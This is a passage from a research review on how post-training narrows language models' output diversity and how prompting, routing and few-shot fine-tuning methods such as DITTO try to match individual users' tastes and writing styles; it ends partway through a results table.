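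Newer studies separate the training stages. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, followed Olmo 3, an open model whose developers publish a copy after each stage. They compared 13 versions of the 7-billion-parameter model on 15 tasks, sampling 16 answers to each prompt. Two lines, Think and Instruct, went through the same three stages with different data. Think learned to imitate worked solutions from two other models, while Instruct learned from a broader mix of sources. A third line, RL-Zero, skipped imitation and DPO. The table shows how the average distance in meaning between answers changed at each stage, as a percentage of the pretrained model's.

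| Line | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | skipped | skipped | −7 | 93% |

In both fully trained lines, answers narrowed most during supervised fine-tuning, before any training on preference comparisons. So neither pooling nor typicality bias can have directly caused most of the narrowing in Olmo 3. They may still have contributed indirectly, because the example answers used for fine-tuning came from models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4, which had themselves been preference-tuned.

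DPO removed much more variety from the Instruct line than from the Think line, which had little left. The two lines are not cleanly comparable, because the developers started the Instruct line from the fine-tuned Think model. Its figure of −38 therefore partly reflects a recovery from an even narrower state. Karouzos and colleagues also had the Think models answer without writing out their reasoning. This lowered accuracy by up to 32% on the hardest tasks and did not restore the variety.

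Training reduces variety of content more than variety of wording. On prompts for short stories, the Think line's score for varied vocabulary rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while the distance in meaning between its stories fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Yet an LLM judge preferred the tuned models' stories to the pretrained model's more than 97% of the time. RL-Zero kept its variety on this task, but its stories were no better than the pretrained model's. It also solved only 50% to 61% of school mathematics problems, compared with 93% for the Think line.

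Some of the lost variety consisted of mistakes and was worth losing. To find out how much, Karouzos and colleagues measured the distance between correct answers alone. On one programming test, less than 10% of the loss remained, so nearly all of it had come from removing wrong programs. On mathematics, 57–64% remained, and on a test of following formatting instructions, 83% remained. Questions about values have no answer key, so nobody can separate right answers from wrong ones in the same way. On prompts from PRISM, a dataset that includes contested topics, the Think line lost 78% of its variety, one of its steepest falls. The measure shows that the answers became more similar, but not which points of view were lost.

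Other measurements also show diversity falling in the early stages. Zhang and colleagues asked successive versions of Tulu 3, a 70-billion-parameter model, to continue poems. Diversity was 45.4% for the pretrained model, 20.8% after supervised fine-tuning and 10.8% after DPO. *I've Seen How This Goes* (Khoriaty, Williams-King and Feng, 2026) measures diversity without embeddings. A pretrained model reads a set of answers in sequence, and the score depends on how hard the last one is to predict from the others. If the answers all follow one pattern, the last one is easy to predict. By this measure, the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 2 lost diversity at every stage, including the final reinforcement learning. In the Olmo 3 Think line, that final stage slightly increased diversity. The Allen Institute for AI trained all three model families with related recipes, so other developers' models may lose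 variety at different points.

Narrowing is also not inevitable. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* compares the spread of a model's answers with a target, such as the spread of people's answers. Depending on the model and the dataset, the model's answers were sometimes more varied than the target. Supervised fine-tuning could bring the spread closer to the target whether it was too narrow or too wide. A later section covers this kind of training for whole populations.

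### How alike are the answers of different models?

All these comparisons are between a tuned model and either an earlier version of itself or a target. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) measured how similar models' answers are to each other. They collected Infinity-Chat, a set of about 26,000 open-ended queries that people had sent to a chatbot, such as requests for a slogan or a product description. They put 100 of these queries to more than 70 models, 50 times each, and reported detailed results for 25 of the models.

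In 79% of cases, a model's answers to the same query had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were nearly as similar, averaging between 0.71 and 0.82 depending on the pair. Two Qwen models wrote identical mottos for a self-help page, and DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o used some of the same phrases to describe a phone case. If these results hold, a user who dislikes one model's generic voice will gain little by switching to another.

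A similarity of 0.8 is hard to interpret without a baseline. Jiang and colleagues used pairs of answers to unrelated queries, which have a similarity of between 0.1 and 0.2. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue that this baseline is far too low, because any two sensible replies to the same query share a topic, a vocabulary and a format, whoever writes them.

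Schaeffer and colleagues reanalysed the original answers from 43 of the models, which Jiang and colleagues had shared with them. They selected pairs that answered the same query with different ideas, such as comparing time to a river and comparing it to a thief. They sorted the answers into ideas in two ways, by clustering the embeddings and by having a language model label the text. With clustering, the pairs had a typical similarity of 0.72, and 32% were above 0.8. With labelling, the typical similarity was 0.70, and 20% were above 0.8. In the original study, under a sampling method meant to increase variety, 61.2% of all pairs of answers to the same query were above 0.8, two to three times the share for pairs with different ideas. The stricter test still shows some convergence, but much less than the original comparison suggested.

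Neither study compared the models with people. The pairs with different ideas also come from models, so a writing style that models share could make those pairs more similar too. Human answers to the same queries would show how much of the similarity is specific to models, but they are hard to get. Schaeffer and colleagues dropped a small pilot with paid online workers because they suspected that language models wrote most of the submissions.

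In its best-known example, *Artificial Hivemind* reports that answers to a request for a metaphor about time "form just two primary clusters", one around rivers and one around weavers. Schaeffer and colleagues repeated the request with 15 mostly newer models and labelled what each answer compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of the answers and a weaver in 13.6%, along with a long list of rarer comparisons. In the original paper's data, the figures were 90.2% and 3.3%. The two-cluster description was therefore wrong, but the answers are concentrated on one image. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, and we don't know how often they would do so if asked today. Time was also one of the least varied of the 12 topics tested in the re-analysis, so it supports the claim of narrow answers more strongly than a typical topic would.

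The two groups also disagreed about the remedy. Jiang and colleagues found that a sampling method meant to increase variety made little difference, and concluded that the solution had to come from training. Schaeffer and colleagues replied that an earlier re-analysis of that method's own human evaluations showed no gain in variety, so its failure is not evidence against other methods. They tried five reworded prompts, including one that asked the model to write as a poet who avoids clichés. Each rewording produced more diverse answers than the plain prompt in 80–92% of comparisons on embedding-based measures. With the strongest rewordings, the most common idea's share of the answers that could be sorted fell from 48% to about 35%. The effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be chance, and the researchers did not assess the quality of the writing. Rewording clearly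 makes answers less alike, but it may do so more by varying how the models express their ideas than by adding new ones.

Jiang and colleagues have since reworded their claims. They now describe the metaphors as "two visually prominent regions in the 2D projection" (a flattened picture of the embeddings), say that the pairs of unrelated answers are "not a matched baseline", and call sampling methods an important part of the solution, alongside training. Their similarity figures have not changed. Schaeffer and colleagues reproduced the main one, finding an average similarity of 0.805 between answers from the same model in a set that included Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. By this measure, the models released in the year after the original study had not become noticeably more varied.

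### Scoring answers that divide people

*Artificial Hivemind* also contains a study of ratings, which the re-analysis did not examine. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 judgements of each item, far more than most preference datasets have. The 31,250 judgements included 18,750 ratings of single answers on a scale from 1 to 5 and 12,500 comparisons between two answers to the same query. Raters often disagreed, and for some pairs of answers, similar numbers chose each option, from a strong preference for one answer to a strong preference for the other.

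The researchers then scored the same answers with 56 language models, six highly ranked reward models and four LLM judges, and correlated the scores with the average human rating. The correlations were markedly lower for answers that people disagreed about most, and for answers that people rated about equally good on average. Jiang and colleagues conclude that reward models favour one of several equally good answers for no reason that people would recognise. RLHF can then magnify this preference.

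Part of this drop would appear even if the judge were equally accurate on all answers, because correlations shrink when one of the two sets of scores covers a narrower range. Both groups have this narrower range: answers chosen for similar quality have similar average ratings, and answers that divide people tend to average near the middle of the scale. The finding held under several ways of choosing the groups, but none of them fully removes this problem.

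The average rating is also a poor target for a reward model. If half the raters give an answer 5 and the other half give it 1, a model that predicts the average of 3 is wrong about every rater. The ratings in Infinity-Chat are more useful as a record of how opinions vary.

### What happens when models rewrite people's texts

Many people use a model to polish their own writing, so the generic voice can also replace the writer's own. Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues studied this with more than 880,000 texts in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025), which *Nature Human Behaviour* published in August 2026. They combined controlled experiments with observations over time, but only the experiments can show that models cause the change.

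In the main experiment, the researchers took 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 abstracts of computer science papers, all written before ChatGPT was released. They had GPT-3.5, Llama 3 70B and Gemini Pro rewrite each text with neutral instructions, such as to rephrase it or correct its grammar. They scored every text for the complexity of its writing and compared how much the scores varied before and after rewriting. The texts were otherwise the same, so the rewriting must have caused the difference.

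The paper reports that variance fell by 21–50%. Because variance is a squared quantity, the typical distance from the average shrank by about 11–29%. Of the 12 combinations of model, source and instruction in the paper's main results, ten showed a statistically significant fall in variance and one showed a fall that could be chance. Variance rose in the remaining one, where Llama 3 corrected the grammar of the abstracts. The meaning mostly survived, with a similarity above 0.95 between original and rewritten text in 87% of cases. All three models are old, and the instructions did not ask them to keep the writer's style, so the figures describe what these models did by default, not what a careful user of a current model would get.

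A further experiment tested how well a writer's traits could still be predicted after rewriting. The researchers trained classifiers to predict age group, gender, personality, political affiliation and other traits from texts by people whose traits were known. On rewritten versions, the classifiers' scores fell by five to nine points out of 100 but stayed above chance. The classifiers also more often mislabelled the author as older, male and a Democrat, whoever had written the text. Rewriting had therefore moved people's texts towards a particular kind of voice, as well as closer together.

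The observations over time are weaker evidence. Sourati and colleagues tracked about 780,000 Reddit stories, local news articles and computer science abstracts, month by month from 2018. In all three, the variance in complexity trended more steeply downward after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, though among the abstracts it was already falling. The share of text that a detector attributed to AI helped predict later changes in variance on Reddit and among the abstracts, but not among the news articles. This kind of link shows that one change came before another, but it can't rule out other explanations, such as a change in who was posting.

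Axios' *AI is changing how we write and speak* (2026) reports that researchers at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development reviewed 740,249 hours of content and found that words ChatGPT favours, such as "delve" and "meticulous", had become more common in everyday conversation. Morteza Dehghani, who oversaw the work by Sourati and colleagues, told Axios that even people who don't use the models start to write more like them. If so, the generic voice would be harder to measure, because the human writing used for comparison would be moving towards it too.

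## Prompting a model for one user, and choosing among models

The two employees from the first section can tell the model how they write, show it some old emails or try another model, instead of accepting a generic email or rewriting it by hand. These remedies don't change a model's weights, so they cost little and take effect immediately.

### What a user can put in the prompt

The simplest remedy is an instruction, such as "two lines, no greeting". Chat services let users save instructions instead of repeating them. In ChatGPT, custom instructions can describe the user's role, preferred tone and usual kinds of output, and they apply to every new conversation (OpenAI, *Personalizing ChatGPT*, 2026). Controls added in December 2025 also let users ask for more or less warmth, enthusiasm, emoji, and headers and lists (Engadget, *You can now tweak how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT's responses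 are*). In the examples on OpenAI's help page *Characteristics in ChatGPT*, the advice on job interviews stays much the same at every setting, while the amount of encouragement or formatting changes. These settings are enough for someone who dislikes emoji, but they won't reproduce the way a particular person apologises.

Stored memory saves the user from repeating information. ChatGPT keeps details that the user asks it to remember and, with permission, draws on recent conversations. OpenAI recommends using memory for lasting facts, such as the user's role and common projects.

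Most people can't describe their own style in much detail, so they may do better to paste in samples of their writing. This is few-shot prompting, which Shaikh and colleagues used as a baseline for the fine-tuning method in the next section. To create an extracted profile, a model reads the samples and describes the author's tone, sentence structure, punctuation habits, and ways of opening and closing. A second request then uses this description instead of the samples. A contrastive prompt shows the author's samples next to samples from other people, which it labels as styles to avoid, and adds measurements such as average sentence length.

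### How close prompted text comes to its author

*PERSONALBENCH* (Sawant, 2026) compared these last three kinds of prompt with a control that had no information about the author. It used posts by 50 people who blogged between 1999 and 2004 and each left at least 250 posts. A language model wrote a neutral summary, one or two sentences long, of each of five posts per person. Qwen 3 32B, a mid-sized open model, then wrote a new post from each summary under all four conditions, producing 1,000 texts.

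Prompting with summaries kept the author's voice out of the task. When Sawant used the opening of the real post as the prompt, an LLM judge attributed half of the control texts to the target author, compared with 22% when the prompt was a summary.

The main measure was LUAR, a model trained on millions of Reddit posts to give texts by the same person similar embeddings. Sawant compared five generated texts at a time with five of the target's real posts. The table also shows two verdicts from an LLM judge.

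| Text compared with the target author | LUAR similarity | Author's style traits found by the judge | Judged to be by the same author |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated, no information about the author | 0.484 | 38% | 22% |
| Generated from five sample posts | 0.508 | 43% | 31% |
| Generated from an extracted profile | 0.502 | 54% | 29% |
| Generated from a contrastive prompt | 0.494 | 45% | 36% |
| Real posts by another author | 0.626 | 39% | 7% |
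| Other real posts by the target | 0.756 | 43% | 30% |

The generated texts scored lower on LUAR similarity to the target author than a stranger's posts did. The best prompt scored only 0.024 above the control, and would have needed to score about 0.14 above it to match the stranger's posts.

The prompts had some effect. LUAR usually rated two sets of generated texts as more similar if they had the same target, with an AUC of 0.918. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen matching pair scores higher than a randomly chosen mismatched one, so guessing gives 0.5. When Sawant compared generated texts with real posts, the AUC for picking out the right author was only 0.632. The model varied its writing between targets, but within a narrow range of its own. Some of the 0.918 may reflect subject matter, because the summaries for each target came from that person's posts.

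In one of the paper's examples, a blogger had marked an anniversary with a list of links to posts from a year earlier. A model, writing from the blogger's profile, opened with "Cheers!!!" and followed it with general remarks about growth and change. Its text was similarly informal but did not reproduce the blogger's habit of writing in links.

LUAR may overstate the gap because it was never trained on text written by a language model, and because a short post written from a summary differs in form from a real blog entry. A smaller run with a second model, GLM-4 32B, also produced scores below the stranger's, from 0.417 to 0.576. Both models are small by current standards, and Sawant ran them in a compressed form that may have removed some subtlety of style.

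### Why the judge preferred the extracted profile

The LLM judge found 54% of the author's style traits in texts written from an extracted profile, 38% in the control texts, and 43% in the author's own posts. Since an imitation can't be more like the author than the author's own writing is, the profile's higher score isn't clear evidence that it produced a better imitation than the control.

Sawant attributes this to how the judge worked. It read ten of the author's posts and turned what stood out into five yes-or-no questions about style, such as whether the author writes in fragments. A separate request then checked each generated text against the questions. The profile method starts in nearly the same way, with a language model reading up to ten posts and writing down what stands out. The generating model follows that description closely, so its text tends to have the features that a language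 model would notice, while the real author's writing has them only some of the time. The score therefore measures how well the model followed a description that leaves out much of what makes the writing recognisable.

The questions were also unstable. Sawant had the judge extract traits three times for each of ten authors, and the sets from different runs overlapped little (0.22 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1). The judge's overall verdict was also unreliable. It accepted 36% of the texts from contrastive prompts as the author's work, but only 30% of the author's real posts. A later section covers the reliability of LLM judges in general.

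### Everyday authors and newer models

In *Catch Me If You Can?* (2025), Wang, Tripto and colleagues had already run a larger test with 400 ordinary writers of news articles, work emails, Reddit posts and blogs. They gave each of six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, five samples of a person's writing and a summary of another text by that person to write that text from. A verification model, trained on human texts to decide whether two texts have the same author, then compared the model's version with the real one. It judged them to be by the same author for 95–97% of news articles, 96–97% of emails, 50–66% of Reddit posts and 17–21% of blog posts.

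The high figures are weaker evidence of imitation than they seem, because the four models that the researchers tested without any samples still passed with 93–94% of news articles and 85–86% of emails. Most of the score for news therefore probably comes from the subject and the genre.

Samples made more difference to emails on another test, in which an attribution model picked the five most likely authors out of 150. The right author was among the five for about 28% of emails generated without samples, about 60% of those generated with five samples, and 80% of real emails. This is encouraging for the blunt employee, but attribution models also use content, so names and recurring business topics in the samples may explain part of the gain.

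Increasing the number of samples from two to ten changed the scores little. Choosing samples on the same topic as the new text made the results worse. For emails, it cut the attribution score from 69% to 36% in a follow-up test. Wang and colleagues suggest that samples on one topic show too little of a writer's range. Someone pasting in old emails would therefore probably do better with varied ones.

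Newer models have not closed the gap. In *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, Gupta and Ishihara (2026) tested six models available in January 2026. They picked 100 Amazon reviewers with very consistent styles, gave each model three reviews by one person, and asked for a review of a different kind of product. A text passed if its LUAR embedding was as close to the samples as texts by one author usually are. Claude Opus 4.5 passed 2.5% of the time and Grok 4.1 Fast passed 1.5% of the time, while GPT-5.2, GPT-5.2 Pro and DeepSeek 3.2 never passed.

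Gemini 3 Pro passed 32.5% of the time, largely by copying. In each batch of 200 reviews it generated, about 700 sentences exactly matched a sentence in the samples, whereas two batches of real reviews by the same people shared only 58. Telling it not to copy barely reduced this. The other models mostly had the opposite problem and repeated the reviewers' favourite expressions less than the reviewers did.

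Detailed style instructions made little difference, raising Claude's pass rate from 2% to 3% and lowering Grok's from 3% to zero. The reviewers' consistency mattered more. Five of the six models more closely imitated reviewers whose reviews were more alike. An unusual style made a reviewer neither easier nor harder to imitate.

Sawant's study and this one both rely on versions of LUAR, so they could share its faults. *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods*, also from 2026, used a different task, in which a model rewrote an existing text in someone else's style, and reached the conclusion in its title. Its prompts included role-play and a prompt the model had written for itself. More elaborate attacks can do better. Gupta and Ishihara cite work in which open models passed as the target author up to 78% of the time, but most users would not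 try such methods.

### What human readers notice

Authorship software may detect differences that no reader would care about. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) relied on readers' judgments instead. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro used instructions and examples to write passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 prize-winning authors. Writers with a postgraduate degree in creative writing did the same task. Readers then compared a model's passage with a human one without knowing which was which.

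The 28 expert readers, who had the same training as the writers, usually rejected the prompted imitations. When judging faithfulness to the author's style, they chose the model's passage about 29% of the time (calculated from the paper's odds ratio of 0.16). The 516 general readers, all college-educated, showed no significant preference on faithfulness, and they chose the model's passage as the better writing about 57% of the time.

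So whether an imitation is good enough depends on who reads it. The general readers also agreed little with one another, which suggests that many had no firm idea of the author's style. Colleagues who have read someone's emails for years may be more like the experts. But the imitated authors were famous, so the models may have known their writing from training as well as from the prompt.

### Do people prefer different models?

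A user who can't get one model to write the way they want may prefer another. A service can make this choice automatically with a router, a program that decides which model's answer each user receives. Routing by user is worthwhile only if users prefer different models.

The best-known source of evidence is Arena, a website where visitors enter a prompt, see answers from two randomly chosen, unnamed models, and vote. *Personalized Benchmarking* (Gârbacea, Wang and Tan, 2026) ranked 20 models separately for each of 115 people who had cast at least 25 votes, then correlated each person's ranking with the overall one, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The average correlation was 0.43 when the rankings used Elo ratings and 0.04 when they used the Bradley–Terry model.

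Gârbacea and colleagues conclude that overall rankings mislead most users, which is a stronger claim than their data can support. A typical person in the study entered about 59 prompts, very few for ranking 20 models. Even if everyone had identical tastes, rankings from so few votes would differ a lot by chance. The same votes also gave 0.43 with one formula and 0.04 with another, which suggests that the individual rankings are unreliable.

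### A choice model with personal tastes

Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026), in *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, avoid ranking models for each person. From about 128,000 Arena votes on 105 models, they estimated how much tastes vary across the whole population of voters. In simplified form, the utility of answer *x* to user *i* is

$$u_i(x) = \sum_k w_{ik}\,f_k(x)\;-\;c_i\,L(x)\;+\;\delta_m$$

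Each $f_k$ is a feature of the answer, such as its length or whether it has a table, or a feature of the model that wrote it. The weight $w_{ik}$ is how much the user likes that feature. It combines the average taste, an adjustment for the kind of prompt and a personal deviation drawn from a normal distribution. *L* is the loss from factual errors, which another language model scored, and $c_i$ is how much the user minds them. The last term, $\delta_m$, is whatever else makes model *m* popular. The chance that the user prefers *x* to *y* is σ(*u*ᵢ(*x*) − *u*ᵢ(*y*)). This is the Bradley–Terry model again, but with a utility that depends on the user.

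For example, the average weight on having a table is 0.16, so a user with average tastes picks an answer with a table over an otherwise identical one σ(0.16) = 54% of the time. But users' weights vary around this average with a standard deviation of 0.78. A user one standard deviation below average has a weight of −0.62 and picks the answer with the table only 35% of the time. Across all users, 42% prefer answers without tables. The same calculation shows that 46% dislike emoji, but only 9% prefer shorter answers.

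The researchers then simulated what a service could gain by acting on these tastes. They had ten models answer 4,916 prompts and drew tastes for 1,000 simulated users from the estimated distribution. The baseline in every comparison was Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had the highest average utility of the ten. If each user had to use one model for every prompt, a model other than Gemini would be best for 53% of them.

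The researchers also tested a preamble, a short list of instructions placed before the prompt. They turned each simulated user's strongest tastes into up to four plain requests, such as keeping the answer short or leaving out links. The table gives predicted win rates against Gemini 2.5 Pro without a preamble. The rows with a preamble use a subset of 100 prompts and 100 users.

| What the service does | Answers generated per request | Win rate |
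|---|---|---|
| Picks the best of ten models' answers for the average user | 10 | 54% |
| Picks the best of ten models' answers for this user | 10 | 65% |
| Picks for this user, with tastes learned from 40 comparisons | 10 | 60% |
| Chooses a model in advance, from the prompt and 40 past choices | 1 | 54% |
| Gives Gemini 2.5 Pro a preamble with the user's tastes | 1 | 68% |
| Chooses a model in advance for this user and adds the preamble | 1 | 72% |
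| Picks from six models' answers with and without the preamble | 12 | 77% |

Knowing the user accounts for 69% of the gain in average utility from picking among ten answers, more than knowing the prompt does. The answers picked for individual users came from models with lower benchmark scores on average than Gemini 2.5 Pro, so choosing a model by its leaderboard rank would not have found them.

In the simulation, the service started with the population's average tastes and learned each user's tastes through comparisons. Each time, it showed the user one answer from the model it currently estimated was best and one from another chosen at random, then updated its estimate based on the user's choice. Ten comparisons closed 29% of the gap between routing for the average user and routing with full knowledge of the user, and 40 closed 58%.

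Much of the benefit of routing comes from having ten answers to choose from, even if one model wrote them all. When the service picked for the user among ten answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro alone, its choice still won 61% of the time. When it had to choose a model before seeing any answers, most of the gain disappeared, partly because a model's answers to the same prompt vary a lot between attempts and partly because the researchers' forecasts of how each model would answer were weak. The preamble is therefore more practical for most services, since it requires only one answer.

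Ten models have only a small advantage over ten answers from one model, which is consistent with the previous section's finding that different models give similar answers. Models that agree on content may still differ in length and formatting, which are what these simulated users care about.

### How far to trust the simulated gains

All of these win rates are predictions, because Fradkin and colleagues collected no new votes to test them. They used the same estimated tastes to write the preambles, choose the answers and score the results. PersonalBench has a similar overlap between method and judge. The problem is less serious here because the range of tastes comes from real votes, but the win rates still depend on the choice model being right. The 68% also assumes that the service knows the user's tastes exactly. Preambles based on 40 comparisons achieved 63% of the gain in utility.

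Links account for 42% of the preamble's gain over a fresh answer without one. For a user who likes links, the choice model assigns value to a link whether or not it works. If links were worth nothing, the preamble would win 61% of the time, routing among ten models 64%, and the two combined 71%.

The researchers also treated every vote as if it came from a different person. They can't tell whether people's lasting tastes differ or each person wants different things on different days. If much of the variation is from day to day, a service would learn less from 40 past choices than the simulation implies. The votes date from 2024 and 2025, and newer models have overtaken all ten models in the comparison. The researchers say their method will still be useful after the exact figures are out of date.

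### Matching a taste and matching a voice

Prompting looks effective in one set of studies and nearly useless in the other because they measure different things. Fradkin and colleagues attribute nearly all of the preamble's benefit to links, emoji, tables and length, which a user can name in a sentence and a model can change on request. LUAR responds to patterns that run through a whole text, including word choice and sentence structure, and most writers couldn't list their own. In PersonalBench, even showing the model five of an author's real posts moved the frequencies of common words only slightly towards the author's. An answer can therefore have the length and layout a reader likes without sounding like any particular person.

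Much of the blunt employee's style can be described in an instruction about length and format, such as "two lines, no greeting". A model that follows it will produce something close to what the employee would have sent. The chatty employee's style is harder to imitate. A model can easily write a longer email with more apologies, but colleagues may recognise which apologies are the employee's own, and neither instructions nor a few pasted samples reliably reproduce those.

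## Fine-tuning on a few examples of a person's writing

The chatty employee could train a model on old emails instead of only prompting one. Sawant, whose PersonalBench scores showed how much prompted text still differs from the person's own writing, expects that closing the gap will take training, but did not test this. Training needs a lot of text, though. Writing a thousand sample emails at five minutes each would take more than 80 hours, and RLHF would also need thousands of comparisons. Wang and colleagues left fine-tuning out of their study of 400 everyday writers because users supply too few samples and a separate model for each user costs too much to maintain.

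A model can be trained on a handful of a person's texts with supervised fine-tuning, but it soon overfits. It learns to reproduce those texts, and nothing in the training singles out phrases the person would never write. Shaikh and colleagues designed DITTO (Demonstration ITerated Task Optimization) to also teach the model what to avoid. DITTO treats the person's own texts as better than anything the model writes, so it uses every sample from the model as a negative example.

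### How DITTO works

The method has four steps, and the last three repeat:

1. Brief supervised fine-tuning. A LoRA adapter learns to imitate the demonstrations, and training stops before it knows them by heart. The resulting model is the starting point for the later steps and also their reference model.
2. Sampling. The current model writes several new answers to the prompt of each demonstration.
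3. Ranking. The demonstrations rank above all of the model's samples, and newer samples rank above older ones.
4. DPO. The model trains for a few steps on pairs from this ranking, then goes back to step 2.

In each batch of pairs, 70% compare a demonstration with a sample from the current model, 20% compare a demonstration with a sample from an earlier round (replayed comparisons), and 10% compare a newer sample with an older one (between-model comparisons).

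In the main tests, each author supplied seven demonstrations, and the model wrote ten answers to each prompt. This gives 70 pairs in the first round, each with the author's demonstration as the better answer. There are no older samples to replay yet. The model takes ten DPO steps with about 24 pairs in each, so it sees every pair three or four times, and then writes 70 new answers. The second round has 70 current pairs, 70 replayed pairs and 700 between-model pairs, because each of the ten new answers to a prompt can be paired with each of the ten old ones. By the fourth and final round, the seven demonstrations have produced 4,480 possible pairs, and training uses only a sample of them.

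Between-model pairs, which rank newer samples above older ones, make up most of the pairs but only a tenth of each batch. Shaikh and colleagues included them because the other pairs all lower the probability of everything except the demonstrations, which risks overfitting when there are only seven. Between-model pairs lower the probability of the oldest samples most and the newest least.

For each pair, DPO tries to reduce the following loss, where $y_w$ is the better text and $y_l$ the worse one:

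$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\lambda \log\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w)} \;-\; \lambda\log\frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l)}\right)$$

At the start, the model and the reference are identical, so both logarithms are zero and σ gives 50%. Suppose training makes each token of a 200-token demonstration 5% more likely and each token of an equally long sample 5% less likely. The difference between the two logarithms is then about 20. With λ at 0.05, the value used in the tests, σ gives 73%. Small changes in each token's probability therefore add up to a clear separation between the two texts. Because the reference stays fixed, the loss measures all the change since the supervised step. If the reference were updated every round, the measured change would restart at zero each time and the model could keep drifting.

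### Tests with 20 authors and 16 users

Shaikh and colleagues first used existing emails and blog posts by ten students and articles by ten news writers. They trained Mistral 7B, a small open model, separately for each of these 20 authors. GPT-4 then compared two generated texts with a real one by the same author and chose the closer match.

They also ran a study with 16 people. Each participant named four email-writing tasks and wrote two emails for each of two of them, starting from a GPT-4 draft if they wished. The participants later compared emails that the different methods produced for the other two tasks, without knowing which method wrote which. The table gives each method's average win rate against all the others in the same test.

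| Method | Students' texts (GPT-4 judge) | News articles (GPT-4 judge) | Participants' emails (own choices) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DITTO | 71.7% | 82.5% | 68.8% |
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 56.8% | 73.9% | 55.5% |
| GPT-4 with the person's texts in the prompt | 63.9% | 53.7% | 51.6% |
| GPT-4 with a prompt the participant wrote | not tested | not tested | 46.9% |
| GPT-4 with the task alone | 31.9% | 19.4% | 27.3% |

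DITTO averaged 77.1% over the two sets of existing texts. It led in all three tests, but its lead over GPT-4 with examples was not statistically significant on the students' texts.

The user study matters more, because the people judging the emails were the ones who would have sent them. But it was small, with 16 participants making 320 choices. Any two methods were compared only 32 times, and each method was in 128 comparisons, of which DITTO won 88. The researchers recruited on Twitter, and many participants were PhD students used to prompting language models. Most people would probably write worse prompts, which makes the poor results of the participants' own prompts more striking. Recruiting this way also limited the study to a narrow range of writers and emails.

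One participant rewrote GPT-4's polite draft about a film into a breathless message full of "OMG" and "lol". When asked for an email about a recipe, the DITTO model imitating this participant wrote a loose, friendly one with double exclamation marks, but it used none of that slang and opened by hoping the friend was well. Given the same request and examples in its prompt, GPT-4 exaggerated the style into a caricature, with a subject line in capitals. The DITTO email is easier to imagine sending, but it is still milder than the participant's own writing.

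### Which parts of DITTO matter

Shaikh and colleagues removed or changed parts of the method one at a time and measured the win rate on the students' texts, where the full version scored 70.1%. Taking all the samples at the start, instead of drawing fresh ones each round, reduced it to 57.3%. Samples from the untrained model show only its initial mistakes, and after a few steps it makes different ones. Updating the reference model every round reduced the win rate to 45.8%, and the researchers suspect overfitting. Removing the replayed comparisons lowered it by 6.5 points, and removing the between-model comparisons lowered it by 2.

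The first few example texts helped most. Compared with training on a single text, training on three raised the win rate by about 12% and training on seven raised it by about 15%. Texts that resembled one another also tended to work better, so someone who writes differently to friends and to managers may need a separate adapter for each.

One of the researchers also tested whether comparisons could replace demonstrations, by judging 500 pairs of emails that Mistral had written. Training on those pairs did not bring the model close to the results of DITTO with four demonstrations. None of Mistral's emails resembled what this person writes, so choosing the better of two gave the model little information about the person's style. Only one person tried this, but the explanation also fits the blunt employee, whose model would never learn to write a two-line email from a hundred choices between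 courteous drafts.

Training DITTO on seven demonstrations took about 15 minutes, compared with two minutes for supervised fine-tuning alone. It also damaged other abilities. In a test with one author's adapter, the model solved 13% of programming problems, down from 31%, and DITTO models sometimes replied that they had no idea how to write code. Switching the adapter off for such requests restored the original score. Tuning that needs so few examples and so little time also helps people who want to remove a model's safeguards, which a later section covers.

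### Is the demonstration always better?

DITTO ranks a person's own texts above the model's. If people value their own texts most, those texts are on average at least as good as anything a model writes, but a particular text may not be better than the model's version. Suppose the blunt employee once wrote "Need till Friday. Data came late." and the model now offers "Can I have until Friday? The data was late." The employee might happily send either, but DITTO treats the second as worse and trains the model to make it less likely.

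Mislabelled pairs of this kind should become more common as the model improves. Shaikh and colleagues found that results got worse after more than six rounds and attributed this to overfitting, but wrong labels may have contributed. The assumption that newer samples are better than older ones is less reliable, and the researchers don't guarantee it. In their tests, models did slightly worse after two rounds than after one.

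The paper also proves that DITTO can in principle produce texts that the person values more than the demonstrations. This is possible only if the demonstrations fall short of the person's ideal, as a hurried email does. Such an improvement helps someone who wants better emails, but not someone who wants a faithful imitation.

Another weakness is the GPT-4 judge, which picked the right author 81.8% of the time when given a student's real text and another student's text on the same topic. Random mistakes at that rate would pull every method's score towards 50% and could not create DITTO's lead. A consistent bias towards some feature of DITTO's texts could create it, but the human participants also put DITTO first, which makes that explanation less likely.

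### Stronger models with better prompts

DITTO's advantage over prompting did not last. In *Tuning-Free Personalized Alignment via Trial-Error-Explain In-Context Learning*, Cho, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tested newer models on the same two collections of texts. Their method, TICL, applies DITTO's idea in the prompt. The model attempts one of the person's writing tasks, compares the result with the real text and explains how the styles differ. The failed attempt and the explanation then go into the prompt for later attempts. GPT-4o judged which of two texts was closer to five of the author's own.

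| Method | Preferred to DITTO, students | Preferred to DITTO, news | Preferred to the author's real text, students | Preferred to the author's real text, news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DITTO on Mistral 7B | – | – | 25% | 10% |
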